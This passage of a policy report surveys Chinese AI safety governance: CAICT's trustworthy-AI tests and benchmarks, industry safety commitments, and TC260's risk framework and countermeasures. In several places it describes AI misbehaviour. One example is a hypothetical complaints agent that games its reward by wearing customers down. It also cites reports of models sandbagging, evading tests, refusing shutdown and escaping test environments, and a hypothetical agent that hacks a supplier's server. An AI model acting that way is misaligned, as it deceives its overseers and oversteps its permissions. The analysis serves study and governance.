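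The funding rules make that plausible. Only staff of host institutions could lead projects under NSFC's special calls. The major programme requires at least four yuan of matching money for every yuan from the state, and few small non-profits could raise that much. Foreign charities must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. Under NSFC's 2026 application rules, a researcher in China without a host institution may apply for two of its ordinary grants if an institution agrees to host them and signs a contract. The records would then probably show the grant under the host's name, so a successful independent researcher would be hard to find.

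## "Trustworthy AI" and the work of CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance

Since April 2021, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has tested companies' products and published the results under the name "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能). This gives companies a reason to do safety research themselves, even without grants.

### What "trustworthy" means

CAICT set out the idea of trustworthy AI in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (July 2021), written with JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the e-commerce company JD. The preface quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 call for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable, which carries over the language of the 2017 Plan. It also cites the G20's AI principles and identifies stability, explainability and fairness as the main concerns.

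The white paper defines trustworthy AI as reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about who is responsible for what, and diverse and inclusive. In *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (MacroPolo, 2021), Matt Sheehan found that these five properties matched a list from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's definition.

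Trustworthiness in this sense differs from alignment. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to handle complaints and rewards it for every complaint it closes. The company wants satisfied customers, but the agent learns to wear people down until they give up. It could still do well on all five properties:

| Property | Why the agent passes |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | It runs without faults, copes with hostile messages and stops when an operator tells it to |
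| Transparent and explainable | It can show which facts in a complaint led to each reply |
| Data protection | It leaks no customer records |
| Clear responsibility | A named manager answers for its mistakes |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | It treats customers of every age, sex and region equally badly |

None of these checks covers what the agent is trying to achieve. An explainability test might expose the problem if the tester looked for a pattern across thousands of conversations, but testing single replies would not.

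CAICT and JD looked beyond current products in recommending caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They also made more practical proposals for new legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and wider use of two privacy techniques, federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can work out one person's record from the results.

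### CAICT's later reports

CAICT's security institute had already written a guide for engineers, *人工智能安全框架（2020年）* (AI Safety Framework, December 2020), and CAICT's later work cites a 2022 edition. Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the AI security firm RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped write the 2020 text, under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. The guide is meant to help companies choose technical defences and build up their abilities in stages, whereas the white paper lists qualities that a finished system should have.

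In December 2024 CAICT combined the two approaches in *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* (AI Risk Governance Report). It kept the five properties as guiding principles and added a cycle of finding, assessing and responding to risks. To find risks, a red team attacks the system with manipulative prompts, hidden triggers and inputs altered to mislead it, while a blue team defends it and looks for poisoned training data. Assessors then estimate how severe and likely each risk is and compare the result with what society will accept. CAICT considers it neither possible nor worthwhile to remove every risk. A company may accept a low-priority risk and keep watching it, or insure against one that could be expensive but would do little harm to society. The company should consider delaying or cancelling a system if it cannot soon reduce a serious risk.

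This kind of assessment depends on probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare disasters. CAICT suggested using probabilistic models and simulations, including simulations of how an incident's effects would spread through social networks. A year later, it acknowledged that the chance of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate.

That admission is in *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (AI Safety Governance Research Report), which CAICT published in January 2026 and which goes furthest into alignment. It recommends three ways of training a model to be safe:

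- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of safe and unsafe answers.
- Group relative policy optimisation, in which it produces several answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours the better ones.

CAICT also discusses models that appear to comply while breaking the rules. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour accordingly. They can set "honeypots", ordinary-looking tasks that reveal abilities the model has been hiding. They can also monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. These methods could catch the complaints agent, or much more harmful behaviour. But CAICT's examples all come from Western groups, including Anthropic, Apollo Research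 and OpenAI, and it does not report that any Chinese company uses these methods.

### How a testing body steers research

CAICT writes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scoring rules. It invites companies to submit their products, issues certificates and publishes the results. A company that wants a better score has to work on what the benchmark measures. Sheehan compared this to the ImageNet contest, which gave computer vision researchers a common target and a way to measure progress. He thought benchmarks for explainability or robustness could do the same.

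The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) supplies participants for CAICT's work. More than 30 organisations helped CAICT set up the AI Safety Benchmark, which began in April 2024 with over 500,000 test inputs and more than 80 templates for prompt attacks. By the 2025 report, the benchmark had over a million test items covering more than 30 types of risk. Version 2.0 groups the tests under content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

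CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for how organisations manage AI risk, so its ideas may reach companies that never take part in testing.

### The 2025 tests

CAICT's first results of 2025, published in May, covered only hallucination. All fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination tests made things up more than 10% of the time, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. CAICT puts the rate above 30% for models that also handle images or sound.

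In July 2025 CAICT tested how fifteen open-weight models respond to malicious coding requests. Nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. To make the test set, CAICT built risky samples from code in real open-source projects and used prompt attacks to turn them into malicious requests. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 methods of attack.

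CAICT published the full results on 24 November 2025, in a separate report that also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main figures:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Refusing advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
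| Rewriting existing code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code in words | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. These are poor results, given that anyone can download the models and remove what safeguards they have. The ratings measure how readily a model helps a person who asks for attack code, not whether it could carry out a whole attack by itself.

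Two smaller results concern reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to elicit such output. CAICT did not name that model, and most of its published results are anonymous, as Ding notes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). This anonymity weakens commercial pressure on developers, since customers cannot avoid a high-risk model without knowing which one it is.

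### The 2026 round

For 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. Ding picked out one test from each of the five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Safety of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
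| AI used for security | How far AI agents can automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | How much of its coding an AI does autonomously |

The tests cover a wide range, and some measure how useful AI is as much as how safe it is. For instance, an agent that automates security work may protect a company's network well without being any easier to control. If CAICT keeps the design of the coding test, the results could be compared directly with those from 2025. No results from this round appear to be public as of early December 2026.

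### The safety commitments

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) on 24 December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and do research on frontier safety. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories.

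In July 2025 CAICT and other members of the CnAISDA network launched an expanded version, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China AI Safety Commitments Framework). It adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and more material on the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

In the expanded version, companies promise to have a specialist team attack their models before releasing or updating them. For large models, the team should focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Companies also promise to disclose their safety measures, what their models can and cannot do, and the possible risks. However, each company sets its own baseline for acceptable risk, and the text does not require companies to publish test results or hold back a model that does badly.

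In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw the original commitments as a sign of convergence. Concordia AI also noted the similarities, but found that the commitments companies made at the May 2024 Seoul summit put more weight on defining thresholds for critical risks.

CAICT then asked signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including how their safety teams were organised and which datasets they used for testing, and encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk. In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as red-team methods, risk baselines and emergency procedures. These disclosures are more informative than a signature, but the companies wrote them themselves. CAICT's 2025 report proposes sandbox tests and work with third parties as future ways to verify such disclosures, which suggests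 that nobody was checking them systematically at the time.

Outside checks are becoming more important as signatories' models improve. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. Because the weights are public, Zhipu cannot recall the model if it missed a problem in its own tests.

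### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 a second body under the industry ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build another safety benchmark. The centre said that current frameworks do not meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standard testing platform (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

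The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many odd or random inputs to find failures. They will look for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The centre's plan covers 31 risks in five categories. The national standard on generative AI services also lists 31 risks in five categories, most of them kinds of unacceptable content. The benchmark may therefore be largely a tool for complying with that standard. If so, "value alignment" would mean agreeing with officially approved values more than following a user's intentions.

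CAICT had complained that different institutions' results were hard to compare because there were no common methods, datasets or measures. A ministry benchmark could solve this if CAICT and others adopt it, but otherwise it will add another set of scores that are hard to compare with the rest.

### What voluntary tests leave out

A company that expects to fail a voluntary test can decline to take it, so a testing body that needs participants has reason to offer tests that companies can pass. Fees would add to this pressure, though it is unclear from CAICT's reports whether companies pay for certification. Such a scheme is likely to favour properties that are easy to score, such as hallucination, which testers can check by comparing a model's answers with known facts. They have no similar reference for checking whether a model has the right goals.

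CAICT partly concedes this in its 2025 report, which describes methods for identifying and testing AI risks as seriously inadequate and says that even hallucination and bias are hard to measure in a standard way. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark for frontier risks, finds broader weaknesses in existing safety tests, which concentrate on known hazards and rely too much on recycled datasets.

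Sheehan defended certification by predicting that the first tests would be crude but would improve. The coding tests support that prediction, since they measured models' help with cyberattacks and produced results that embarrassed the industry. The 2024 benchmark had included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, and Ding had criticised CAICT for then narrowing its scope to hallucination. Ding withdrew that criticism after reading the coding results. However, CAICT did not need companies to volunteer for the coding tests, because the models were free to download, so the tests are stronger evidence of CAICT's ability to run a demanding test than of companies' willingness to sign up for one.

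Better tests of the same kind will help most with dangers that show up in a model's output, such as working attack code. Hidden goals are harder to test for. CAICT itself cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely in tests than in ordinary use. Such a model could earn a certificate because it detected that it was being tested.

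## How the AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risks, from version 1.0 to 3.0

CAICT and the industry ministry's research centre each drew up its own list of risks to test. TC260 has tried to supply a common list in the Framework. Compliance is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use the Framework as a benchmark when they supervise companies. How the Framework classifies a risk can therefore influence whom regulators expect to deal with it.

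### Authors and release dates

TC260 has released every version during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Geopolitechs credits the CAC with orchestrating the release of version 1.0. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes TC260's job as turning cybersecurity policy from higher authorities into detailed guidance that industry can follow. TC260 had already told developers how to build a "clean" training dataset, with sensitive political content removed.

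Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. TC260 released it with the national computer emergency response team, which coordinates responses to cyberattacks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Version 3.0 came out at the opening ceremony of the 2026 Cybersecurity Week in the eastern city of Jinan.

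The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the reasons for a new version. Over the previous year, models had become better at planning long tasks and remembering earlier steps, and products had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 expects automated attacks to change the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and dangers in cyberspace to spread into the physical world. It also calls for vigilance about self-improving AI, in case the technology advances faster than people's ability to foresee and control it.

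### From a risk to a remedy

In every version, TC260 has used the same basic method, which Xinhuanet describes as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance" (风险分类、技术应对、综合治理). Each version sorts risks into types, proposes technical countermeasures for each type, adds measures for governments, companies and other organisations, and ends with guidelines for people who build or use AI.

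In version 1.0, for example, TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On the technical side, it told developers to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data and to get better at tracing what their systems are ultimately used for. It also wrote separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public.

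TC260 matched countermeasures to groups of risks, so a risk's group matters more than its individual entry. Version 1.0, for example, lists six risks from models and algorithms but only two countermeasures for them: making AI more explainable and following secure development standards.

In version 2.0, TC260 rewrote the guidelines around the life cycle of an AI system, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 keeps that approach, with separate guidance for research and development, deployment, operation and use. A company that trains a model and sells a service built on it can follow the guidance in the order it does the work.

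State television reported after the release of version 3.0 that, under the governance measures, government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described three layers of assessment, in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. Version 3.0 also promotes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new technology under supervision and with some room for mistakes.

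China still lacks some of the tests these assessors would need. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which also helped to draft version 3.0, told the same programme that the country has no regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails. The Framework classifies all three problems as inherent risks.

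### Inherent, application and derivative risk

TC260 bases its three types of risk on three ways of looking at AI. As information technology, AI consists of models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, which unavoidably have defects or weaknesses that create inherent risks (内生安全风险). As a tool, AI is open to mistaken use, overuse and malicious use, which create application risks (应用安全风险). As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI can disturb social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might escape human control. TC260 calls these effects derivative risks (衍生安全风险), which the English half of the document translates as both "secondary" and "derivative".

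A medical chatbot can pose all three kinds of risk. If it invents a dose, that is an inherent risk. If a swindler uses it to write convincing advertisements for a fake cure, that is an application risk. If hospitals rely on it so heavily that they stop training enough doctors, that is a derivative risk.

The table below gives all the inherent risks in version 3.0, the three groups of application risk that TC260 puts first, and the general scope of derivative risk.

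| Type | Group | Dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models | Hallucination; unreliable safeguards; hostile inputs and tampering; behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Inherent | Algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; weak robustness |
| Inherent | Data | False or biased content; unclear sources; poor labelling; poisoning; mishandled data; false statements about people; flawed synthetic data |
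| Inherent | Computing and supply chain | Faults in chips and computing networks; faulty software components; interrupted supplies |
| Application | Agents | Stolen identities and excessive permissions; faulty planning; compromised tools; corrupted or stolen memory |
| Application | Embodied AI | Misread surroundings; injury and damage; harmful relations with people; failures that spread through a group |
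| Application | Effects on cybersecurity | Easier attacks; outdated defences; attacks that agents start by themselves |
| Derivative | Society and human control | Effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics; escape from human control |

Most of the inherent risks would be familiar to engineers anywhere. One entry, for example, covers synthetic data, which a model produces and developers then use for training. If developers keep adding such data to training sets without checking it, the next model loses rare cases, reflects the real world less accurately and magnifies earlier mistakes. An attacker might also be able to infer the private records behind the synthetic data.

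The four agent risks correspond to four steps in how an agent works. An agent needs an account and permissions, but someone can steal the account or the owner can set the permissions too broadly. When it makes a plan, it may misunderstand the request or have its goal hijacked. When it uses outside tools, they could give it false data. Finally, it stores what it has learned, so an attacker could plant a false memory that influences its later decisions.

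Embodied AI means AI with a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving vehicle. The risks TC260 covers for it include technical failures, such as a camera misreading a scene when the light suddenly changes, and emotional dependence on machines designed to seem human. TC260 also considers groups of machines. For example, one faulty robot in an automated warehouse could cause a chain of accidents if the others depend on its signals.

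Application risks take up about six pages of the Chinese text, roughly twice as many as inherent risks and three times as many as derivative ones.

### An agent that attacks a network to finish its task

Suppose a company asks an agent to recover a lost file, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server because it has worked out that a copy is there. The task was legitimate and nobody told the agent to attack anything.

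Under effects on cybersecurity, TC260 lists almost exactly this case, in which an agent with a proper task breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. That makes the break-in an application risk. But TC260 defines application risk as mistaken use, overuse or malicious use, and the company did none of these, unless giving the agent too much freedom counts as mistaken use.

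The inherent risk of "behaviour that departs from expectations" fits at least as well. It covers models that break rules and take permissions or resources without authorisation to reach a goal. One of TC260's examples is a model that broke out of its test environment into real outside systems to improve its score. The entries on faulty planning and excessive permissions could also apply. If nobody could stop the agent, the derivative risk of escape from human control could apply too.

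The classification affects who would have to fix the problem. Developers would mainly handle inherent faults, by training the model differently and testing it harder, while companies using the agent would mainly handle application faults, by restricting its permissions, isolating it from other networks and monitoring it. TC260 attributes autonomous attacks to both weak constraints on the model and weak isolation and monitoring. Covering both is sensible engineering because any one safeguard may fail, but it also leaves developers and users free to blame each other after an incident.

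The overlap between inherent and application risks predates agents. Version 1.0 listed hallucination as an inherent risk but put accidents caused by hallucinations, in fields such as transport and medicine, under application risk. Version 3.0 also puts robots that injure people because their underlying model hallucinated under application risk. TC260 seems to use "application" for harm that occurs once a system is in use, whether or not anyone misused it.

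### An open-weight model without its safeguards

The distinction between inherent and application risks is clearer when someone downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to obey any request and passes it on. TC260 classifies the possibility of removing the safeguards as an inherent risk, along with the developer's inability to repair every copy. Removing the safeguards is a deliberate act, but the weakness exists before anyone exploits it. If someone then uses the retrained model to write malware, the harm falls under application risk, where TC260 lists the spread of attack capabilities to people with little skill.

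Treating removable safeguards as a model fault gives developers a reason to look for safeguards that survive retraining. Version 3.0 also specifies prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models, according to a state television presenter quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost on a Chinese-language site in Canada. The presenter called these prohibitions "red lines", but punishing someone who violated them would require a separate law.

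TC260 also criticises closed models in the same entry. It says that their developers design the safeguards alone, that outsiders can hardly inspect these safeguards and users cannot adjust them, and that the safeguards account poorly for context. Criticising both open and closed models suits Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which publish their weights. The criticism of closed models has some merit, since a safeguard that nobody outside the company can examine may be weaker than the company believes.

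### What changed between the versions

According to Wen, version 1.0 covered inherent and application risks, 2.0 added derivative risks such as challenges to employment, and 3.0 turned to agents. Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern in 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. These accounts are broadly right, but several of these subjects had already appeared in some form in 2024.

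| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Main types of risk | Inherent and application | 2.0 added derivative risk |
| Open-weight models | Only flaws that spread when developers reuse a model | 2.0 added abuse of open-source models; 3.0 lists removable safeguards as an inherent risk |
| Jobs | Changing views of employment, under ethical risks | 2.0 treated challenges to employment as a derivative risk |
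| Agents | No separate category | 3.0 added a category and an appendix on managing their risks |
| Embodied AI | Self-driving as one example of real-world risk | 3.0 added a category |
| Automated cyberattack | A tool for human attackers | 3.0 added attacks that an agent starts by itself |
| Escape from human control | The last of the ethical risks | A derivative risk in 3.0, with related behaviour also listed as inherent |
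| Theft of and tampering with models | One entry under models and algorithms | 3.0 puts stolen weights under computing and tampering under hostile inputs |
| Guidelines | Arranged by audience | Arranged by stage of the life cycle since 2.0 |

Weapons are the clearest example of a risk the framework has covered from the start. In version 1.0, released in 2024, TC260 listed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with missiles, under the misuse of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The same entry covered cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit weaknesses. Official Chinese concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction was therefore on record a year before version 2.0.

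The new entries on agents are a bigger change. In 2024, TC260 described AI seizing control from people as something that might happen "in the future", and otherwise focused mostly on people using AI badly. By 2026, it was citing industry reports of models that had already refused to shut down or hidden their abilities from testers.

TC260 also reorganised the application risks. Version 1.0 sorted them by where the harm would occur, whether in cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking or ethics. Version 3.0 begins with two kinds of system, agents and embodied AI. A robot maker can now find many of the relevant dangers in one place. The change also adds to the overlap between categories, because an agent's attack on a network can fall under both agents and cybersecurity.

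Version 1.0's entry on bias gave ethnicity, religion, nationality and region as examples of discrimination, but version 3.0's gives no examples. TC260 also removed intellectual property from the inherent data risks and now refers more generally to the legality of data sources. This is a small loss for authors and artists, at least in the text, although "legality" could still cover copyright.

The opening principles changed more noticeably. In 2024 they included safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". The principles in version 3.0 omit that line and call for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. TC260 also added threats to human survival to the dangers that demand timely action, and added a fifth principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The Framework now names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international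 work. These changes make the Framework easier to present abroad, which may be part of their purpose, since TC260 publishes it in Chinese and English.

### Export controls as a safety risk

Under computing and supply chain risks, TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, which could leave others without chips, software, tools and services. It names no country, but the obvious target is the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Version 1.0 had a similar warning without the word "services", which could cover cloud computing or access to foreign models.

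Western lists of AI risks usually leave out trade restrictions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, groups the risks of advanced AI into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, according to Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026). Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with weapons, malfunctions include errors and misaligned goals, and systemic risks include effects on jobs, intellectual property and the supply of information. Much of the Framework would fit into these groups, but none of his examples is a trade restriction.

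Including supplies is reasonable on engineering grounds, because a hospital that can no longer get security updates for its AI software has a safety problem, whatever the reason. But TC260 classifies supply disruption as an inherent risk, a type it defines by technical defects and weaknesses, and a failure to deliver chips is not a technical defect. The language about malicious obstruction also has more to do with a trade dispute than with engineering. TC260 was evidently not against export controls in general, since in version 1.0 it told Chinese providers to comply with them when supplying models and algorithms abroad.

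Version 1.0 has other entries that a Western list would be unlikely to include. It lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten, and it includes the risk that AI will change traditional views on having children.

The supply-chain entry means work on Chinese chips and software can count as safety work. In its 2024 call, NSFC already asked applicants, including those working on alignment, to describe tests on Chinese-made hardware. No public evidence links that request to the Framework, but developers of domestic chips can now cite a national safety document to support their grant applications.

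## The technical countermeasures the Framework calls for

TC260 listed 21 technical countermeasures in version 1.0 of the Framework, which ends with a table matching every risk to numbered countermeasures. In most of the 21, TC260 tells companies to obey existing law or to use methods that were already common in 2024, such as filtering data and labelling output. Only one explicitly calls for more research and development, on technology for testing AI-generated content. TC260 wanted this technology as a defence against "cognitive warfare", which includes the use of fake news and social media bots to shape public opinion.

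In version 3.0, the countermeasures take up about twelve pages of English text, up from about four in 2024, and those against application risks take up the most space. Carrying out a measure can require research even if TC260 doesn't ask for any, because no existing method works well enough for some of these risks.

### Explainability

TC260's concern about explainability is largely practical. When nobody can follow how a model reached an output, people struggle to predict its behaviour, correct its errors quickly or establish who is responsible. In version 1.0, TC260 said developers should keep improving explainability so that they can clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning, technical interfaces and results. Any competent company can document its interfaces, but explaining a large model's reasoning is an open research problem.

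Researchers can investigate why a model gave a particular answer by changing parts of the input and watching how the output changes. If a bank's model rejects a loan application but accepts the same application with a different postcode, the postcode affected the decision. Researchers can also record activity inside the neural network, look for patterns that correspond to concepts, and then strengthen or suppress a pattern to check that it affects the answer. Neither approach fully explains why a large model answered as it did. Reading a reasoning model's written steps is not enough either, because they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

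### Robustness and adversarial training

Version 1.0 covers robustness only briefly. TC260 addressed four separate risks (bias, weak robustness, theft or tampering, and hostile inputs) with one sentence, which calls for developers to follow secure development standards and remove as many flaws as possible. This is sound advice for any software, but it includes no method for preventing, for example, a sticker on a road sign from confusing a self-driving car.

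Version 2.0 was more specific, and its technical measures include adversarial training, according to Geopolitechs. To do this, developers attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct responses, and train the model again. They repeat the process as new attacks appear. Mathematically, the goal is to find the weights that minimize the largest error an attacker can cause by changing the input.

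Adversarial training protects best against attacks that resemble those the developers tried. Language models are harder to protect than image classifiers because an attacker can phrase a request in countless ways. By version 3.0, TC260 was also warning about malicious instructions inserted into a model's input and about attackers who alter the weights directly. Adversarial training can help with inserted instructions but does little against someone who can alter the weights, so developers also need access controls and checks that the weight files are unchanged.

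### Safety alignment in training

In version 3.0, TC260 lists insufficient safety alignment during training as a risk, saying that it leaves models unable to "internalise" (内化) safety rules. Internalising a rule takes more than learning to refuse bad requests. A model may learn to refuse questions that contain the word "bomb" but still answer the same question posed as a chemistry exercise. A model that had internalised the rule would refuse both, because they serve the same purpose.

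The usual training methods, which CAICT also recommends, reward good answers or show the model examples of them. Developers can use these methods today, but no one can reliably confirm that a model has absorbed a principle and will follow it in unfamiliar situations. TC260 already hinted at this gap in its Version 1.0 guidelines for developers, when it asked them to "come up with effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" under control. This was a request for new research, although TC260 put it beside a reminder to check for bias and gave no more detail. "Value" risks can also include political ones, so this alignment work could partly serve content security.

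### Data quality, provenance and poisoning

Version 1.0 lists six countermeasures for training data and two for models. Much of the work on data is legal compliance. TC260 told developers to respect privacy and copyright, use accurate and diverse data from lawful sources, filter out bad material, and comply with rules on exports and cross-border data.

Version 3.0 describes the technical problem more fully. TC260 warns of developers who keep no record of their training data, and of attackers who tamper with that data to corrupt the model's weights. It also warns that attackers can poison systems already in use by altering the document libraries, web pages or stored memories that a model uses.

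Developers already know how to record the provenance of training data. For each document, they store the source, date, licence and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the contents. Any change to the document changes the hash. If a source later proves to be poisoned, the developer can find everything that came from it and see which models used it. But the developer cannot tell from these records whether a document was harmless in the first place. Detecting a small amount of carefully written poison among billions of pages is still a research problem.

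### Privacy and unlearning

In version 1.0, TC260 treated privacy mainly as a matter of following the rules when a company collects, stores, uses or deletes data. But even after a hospital erases a patient's record from its database, a model trained on that record may still be able to repeat it. In version 3.0, TC260 says that sensitive information can lie hidden in a model's parameters, and it names information that the model has not "forgotten" (遗忘) as a possible cause of leaks.

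Machine unlearning is the research field that deals with this problem. The most reliable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models, so that a deletion affects only one of them, though the combined system may perform less well. A cheaper technique trains the finished model to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities. It is hard to prove that the information is gone, because a model that no longer gives a patient's name in response to ordinary questions might reveal it after a cleverer prompt or a little retraining. Unlearning therefore needs new methods and tests, whereas most of what TC260 asked for in 2024 was compliance.

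### Keeping weapons material out of training data

In one sentence of version 1.0, TC260 says developers should select training data strictly to exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The sentence does not define "sensitive" or set a test that the finished model must pass, and its examples do not include radiological weapons. Sheehan and Singer quote almost identical wording from version 2.0.

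A model that has learned how to make a nerve agent can refuse to explain it, but a jailbreak or some retraining may overcome the refusal. If data exclusion keeps the model from ever learning the method, an attacker can't extract it. This matters most for open-weight models. TC260's other weapons measures in version 1.0 were to cut features that people might abuse and to trace what a system is ultimately used for. Both depend on a company that runs the service, so unlike data exclusion, they don't help once someone has copied the model to a private computer.

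TC260's table of risks and measures in version 1.0 pairs data exclusion with harmful training content and data leaks, not with the misuse of weapons technology. This suggests that the drafters were thinking at least partly about protecting secrets. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 includes the exclusion among its countermeasures to catastrophic misuse.

A developer who wanted to follow the instruction would first decide which subjects to exclude. The developer would then flag documents with a quick search for suspicious terms and use a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, to select which of those to remove. After training the main model on what was left, the developer would test its knowledge of both weapons and ordinary science. Deciding how much to filter is hard because a broad filter removes papers on vaccines and pesticides, while a narrow one leaves fragments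 that a capable model could put together.

Experiments suggest that filtering can work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without material related to biological threats. They then retrained the filtered models on that material to try to restore the knowledge. The models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

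Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, got a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It used a classifier to remove harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filtered model lost about a third of its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge but kept its useful abilities.

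Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that the developer of Kimi, a Chinese family of models, had curbed cyber offence. Filtering may be less effective against cyberattacks than against pathogens, because hacking probably depends so much on general programming skill that removing examples of attacks from the training data would leave most of the ability intact. Making a pathogen may depend more on specialised facts, but filtering could become less effective there too as models get better at reasoning from basic science.

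Filtering training data also fails when the model can look up the missing material. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents when the user asks a question and adds what it finds to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in this way. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning in version 2.0 of TC260's Framework that extremists and terrorists might acquire weapons knowledge through retrieval. To prevent this, a company would also have to filter the documents its system can search and monitor what people ask, but no company can do either when the model runs on a private computer.

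The basic method of data exclusion is already known, and any Chinese developer could start using it on its next model. Researchers still need to establish how accurate the filters are and whether the results from small models hold for much larger ones. Data exclusion cannot be applied to models that have already been released.

### Watermarks and traceability

People may mistake deepfakes and other unlabelled AI output for human work. In version 1.0, TC260 asked companies to label output clearly and proposed rules for explicit labels, which users can see, and implicit labels, which software can detect. It also proposed digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 named watermarking as a technical measure and called on companies to apply watermarks and keep logs while a system is running.

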